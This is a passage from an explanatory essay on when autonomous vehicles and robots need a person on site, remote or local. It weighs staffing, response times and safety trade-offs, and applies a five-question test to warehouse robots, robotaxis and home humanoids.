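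The evidence on delay, attention and staffing suggests that whether a person is needed on site depends on the remote operator's role. Remote assistance is appropriate when the vehicle has stopped safely and the question is clear. Remote driving is harder to justify except at low speed, over a short distance and with a good connection. Remote monitoring can catch problems that build up slowly, such as cars gathering in a traffic jam, but it is a poor substitute for a safety driver when danger comes suddenly.

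Waymo could reply that its software, not its remote staff, has replaced the driver. The criticism of remote operators would then matter less, and the safety of the service would depend on whether the software can manage without any standby driver.

### The case against presence

Putting a person next to a dangerous machine can get them killed. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found 41 robot-related workplace deaths in the US between 1992 and 2017. In most, a robot hit the worker, often during maintenance. Roughly a thousand US truck and delivery drivers die at work each year. An observer in an automated truck would face many of the same crashes, so a rule requiring one has to prevent enough harm to others to justify that risk.

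Requiring a person on site also takes more staff. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman describes the industry's argument that each vehicle with an on-board safety driver needs its own worker, while a remote operator can oversee several vehicles. Waymo would need about 43 times as many people on duty to put one in each car.

That cost could also affect safety. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars disrupt emergency services but, according to the company's data, cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers. If the data are right and a presence rule made the service unaffordable, some passengers would instead travel in cars with human drivers, where the risk of serious injury is higher. This is a good argument against requiring a permanent driver in a robotaxi with a long safety record, but a weak one when a new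 company has no such record.

A person on site may not be paying attention, as the Tempe crash showed, or may have no way to control the system. Some automated vehicles have no driver's seat or on-board controls, as the Law Commission (2023) points out, so an employee inside one might be unable to steer it. A rule requiring someone on site therefore also has to specify the controls and training that person must have.

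Rules that require a person on site may do the most harm to people with the fewest alternatives. A rural clinic may have to cancel a treatment if its only doctor must be in the building. A driverless car gives a blind person more independence, but they lose some of it if the company must put an attendant in each car and can't find enough attendants to run cars at night.

Engineers can also remove some of the physical work. US truck drivers who stop at the roadside have to put out warning devices, usually triangles, which a truck with no one aboard cannot do. In October 2025 federal regulators gave Aurora a temporary waiver to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Motorised doors would save a robotaxi company from paying someone to close doors left open.

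### Part of the time, or a short drive away

A regulator can require a person on site only until a company has some evidence that the machine can work without one, as California does with its rule for test drivers. The same reasoning supports bringing people back after a serious failure or a major software change.

Whether a person must be on site can also depend on the place or time. For example, a robotaxi company could put drivers back in its cars only near schools at the start and end of the school day, which would be far cheaper than having drivers in the cars all the time.

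A third option is to keep trained staff within a set travel time of the system. Suppose a company promises to reach any stopped car in San Francisco within 15 minutes. At an average of 20 km/h, a van covers 5 km of road in that time, or perhaps 4 km in a straight line. One depot could serve about 50 square km, so three or four might cover the city's roughly 120 square km.

That promise would fail on the worst days. During the December 2025 power cut, people had to retrieve up to about 60 stopped Waymo cars. If all 60 had needed help at once and each had taken half an hour to clear, ten crews would have needed three hours, and finishing within one hour would have taken 30 crews. Traffic jams would also have slowed the crews' vans, so a travel-time rule should apply to bad evenings, not just to the yearly average.

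Rudin and colleagues suggest useful measures for such a rule, including how quickly someone responds to a stopped vehicle, how many vehicles need recovery and how often vehicles disrupt emergency crews. California now requires companies to report when their driverless vehicles become immobilised. Texas will require emergency response plans following incidents in which robotaxis blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). These plans will help only if they commit companies to providing enough people.

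Police and firefighters can sometimes act as the on-site staff. California requires manufacturers to give them access to manual override systems, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Relying on them makes sense when a car blocks an ambulance and they are already there, but it is harder to defend as the normal way to wake a passenger.

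### Five questions to ask

The following test is a synthesis of the evidence on delay, attention, staffing and local backup. No regulator has adopted it.

1. **Can the machine reach a minimal risk condition alone?** It must do so without hurting anyone on the way, which the Cruise car did not.
2. **Does the time budget close?** A remote person must be able to notice the danger, understand it and act before the harm occurs, in every case that the machine cannot handle by itself.
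3. **Are untrained people within reach?** They may get hurt, and they may not know how to help.
4. **Might hands be needed?** If so, the important figure is how long the work can wait.
5. **Could many machines fail at once?** Staff who can rescue one machine may be unable to rescue fifty.

If the machine can't make itself safe and a remote person would act too late, someone has to be next to it with a working control. That person must also be alert, which may mean short shifts. If even a person beside the machine would be too slow, the company has to limit the machine's speed, force or surroundings instead.

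If the machine can make itself safe but may still need physical help, trained staff should be able to reach it before the delay causes serious harm. They usually have less time when untrained people are within reach of the machine. A company needs more staff if many of its machines could fail at once, and that risk may justify limiting the size of its fleet. Where the machine can stop safely and nobody is near it, remote supervision is probably enough.

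The company needs to support these answers with evidence, because most machines look safe in normal operation. For example, it could cut the connection without warning during a trial and measure how often the machine reached a safe state. It could also record each time someone had to touch the machine and how long that person took to arrive.

### A warehouse robot, a robotaxi and a home humanoid

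| Question | Fenced warehouse robot | Robotaxi | Home humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk condition alone? | Yes, it stops | Usually | Not reliably, as it may fall |
| Time budget closes? | Yes, while the fence is shut | Only after a safe stop | Not for contact with people |
| Untrained people within reach? | No | Yes | Yes, most of the time |
| Hands needed? | Yes, but they can usually wait | Yes, sometimes within minutes | Yes, sometimes within seconds |
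| Many failures at once? | Yes, mostly at a financial cost | Yes, and the cars may block streets | Yes, for example after a faulty update |

A warehouse robot that works in a fenced area doesn't need someone on site at all times. If it drops a box, it can stop and wait for a technician, and the company loses only time. Opening the gate to the area should cut the robot's power, so that a worker cannot walk in while the robot is moving.

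The danger comes when someone enters the fenced area to repair the robot. That worker should lock the power off and keep the key, so that nobody can restart the robot remotely by mistake. For the hardest repairs, a colleague should be outside the fence, ready to help. In this case, the evidence supports keeping people away from the robot most of the time and giving anyone who has to go inside complete authority over it.

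A robotaxi needs a trained driver on board during early testing, because there is not yet good evidence that its software can handle sudden dangers, and a remote assistant would react too late. Once there is, the driver can leave. The company should then keep local staff within a set travel time, and enough of them to cope with a power cut or a festival. An automated truck on a fast road should meet a stricter standard, since it takes longer to stop and may have nowhere safe to stop.

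Local staff would not have prevented the Santa Monica collision, and an ambulance might have arrived before them. Local staff would be more useful when a passenger is asleep, a door is open or a street is blocked. If a passenger does not respond and may be ill, the remote assistant should still call 911 at once.

Humanoid robots in the home are the hardest case. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for Neo, which weighs about 30 kg, and planned to have staff guide it remotely through chores it had not learned. Remote guidance could work for folding laundry, but it would not stop the robot from falling on a toddler, because the operator would see the fall too late.

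A company is unlikely to put an employee in every home, so the person on site would have to be a capable adult who lives there. That adult would need a short training session and a stop control that makes the robot let go and sit down safely. When the robot works near a baby or anyone else who cannot move out of its way, the adult should be in the same room. The robot still needs limits on its force and speed, because even an adult in the room might react too slowly.

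The robot could do much more without supervision in an empty room with the door shut, where its situation would be much like the warehouse robot's. It would have to stop when someone opened the door. A family could let it clean the kitchen at night, provided it did not use the stove.

Many of the people who might most want a care robot cannot act as its backup. A frail person who lives alone, for example, cannot step in if the robot fails while lifting them out of bed. For now, a robot should do that job only when a care worker is in the room. Lighter tasks, such as bringing a glass of water, might be acceptable with a slow, soft robot and a local responder on call, like the services that already send someone when an older person presses an alarm. But the responder may take half an hour to arrive, so the robot must never be able to trap the person.
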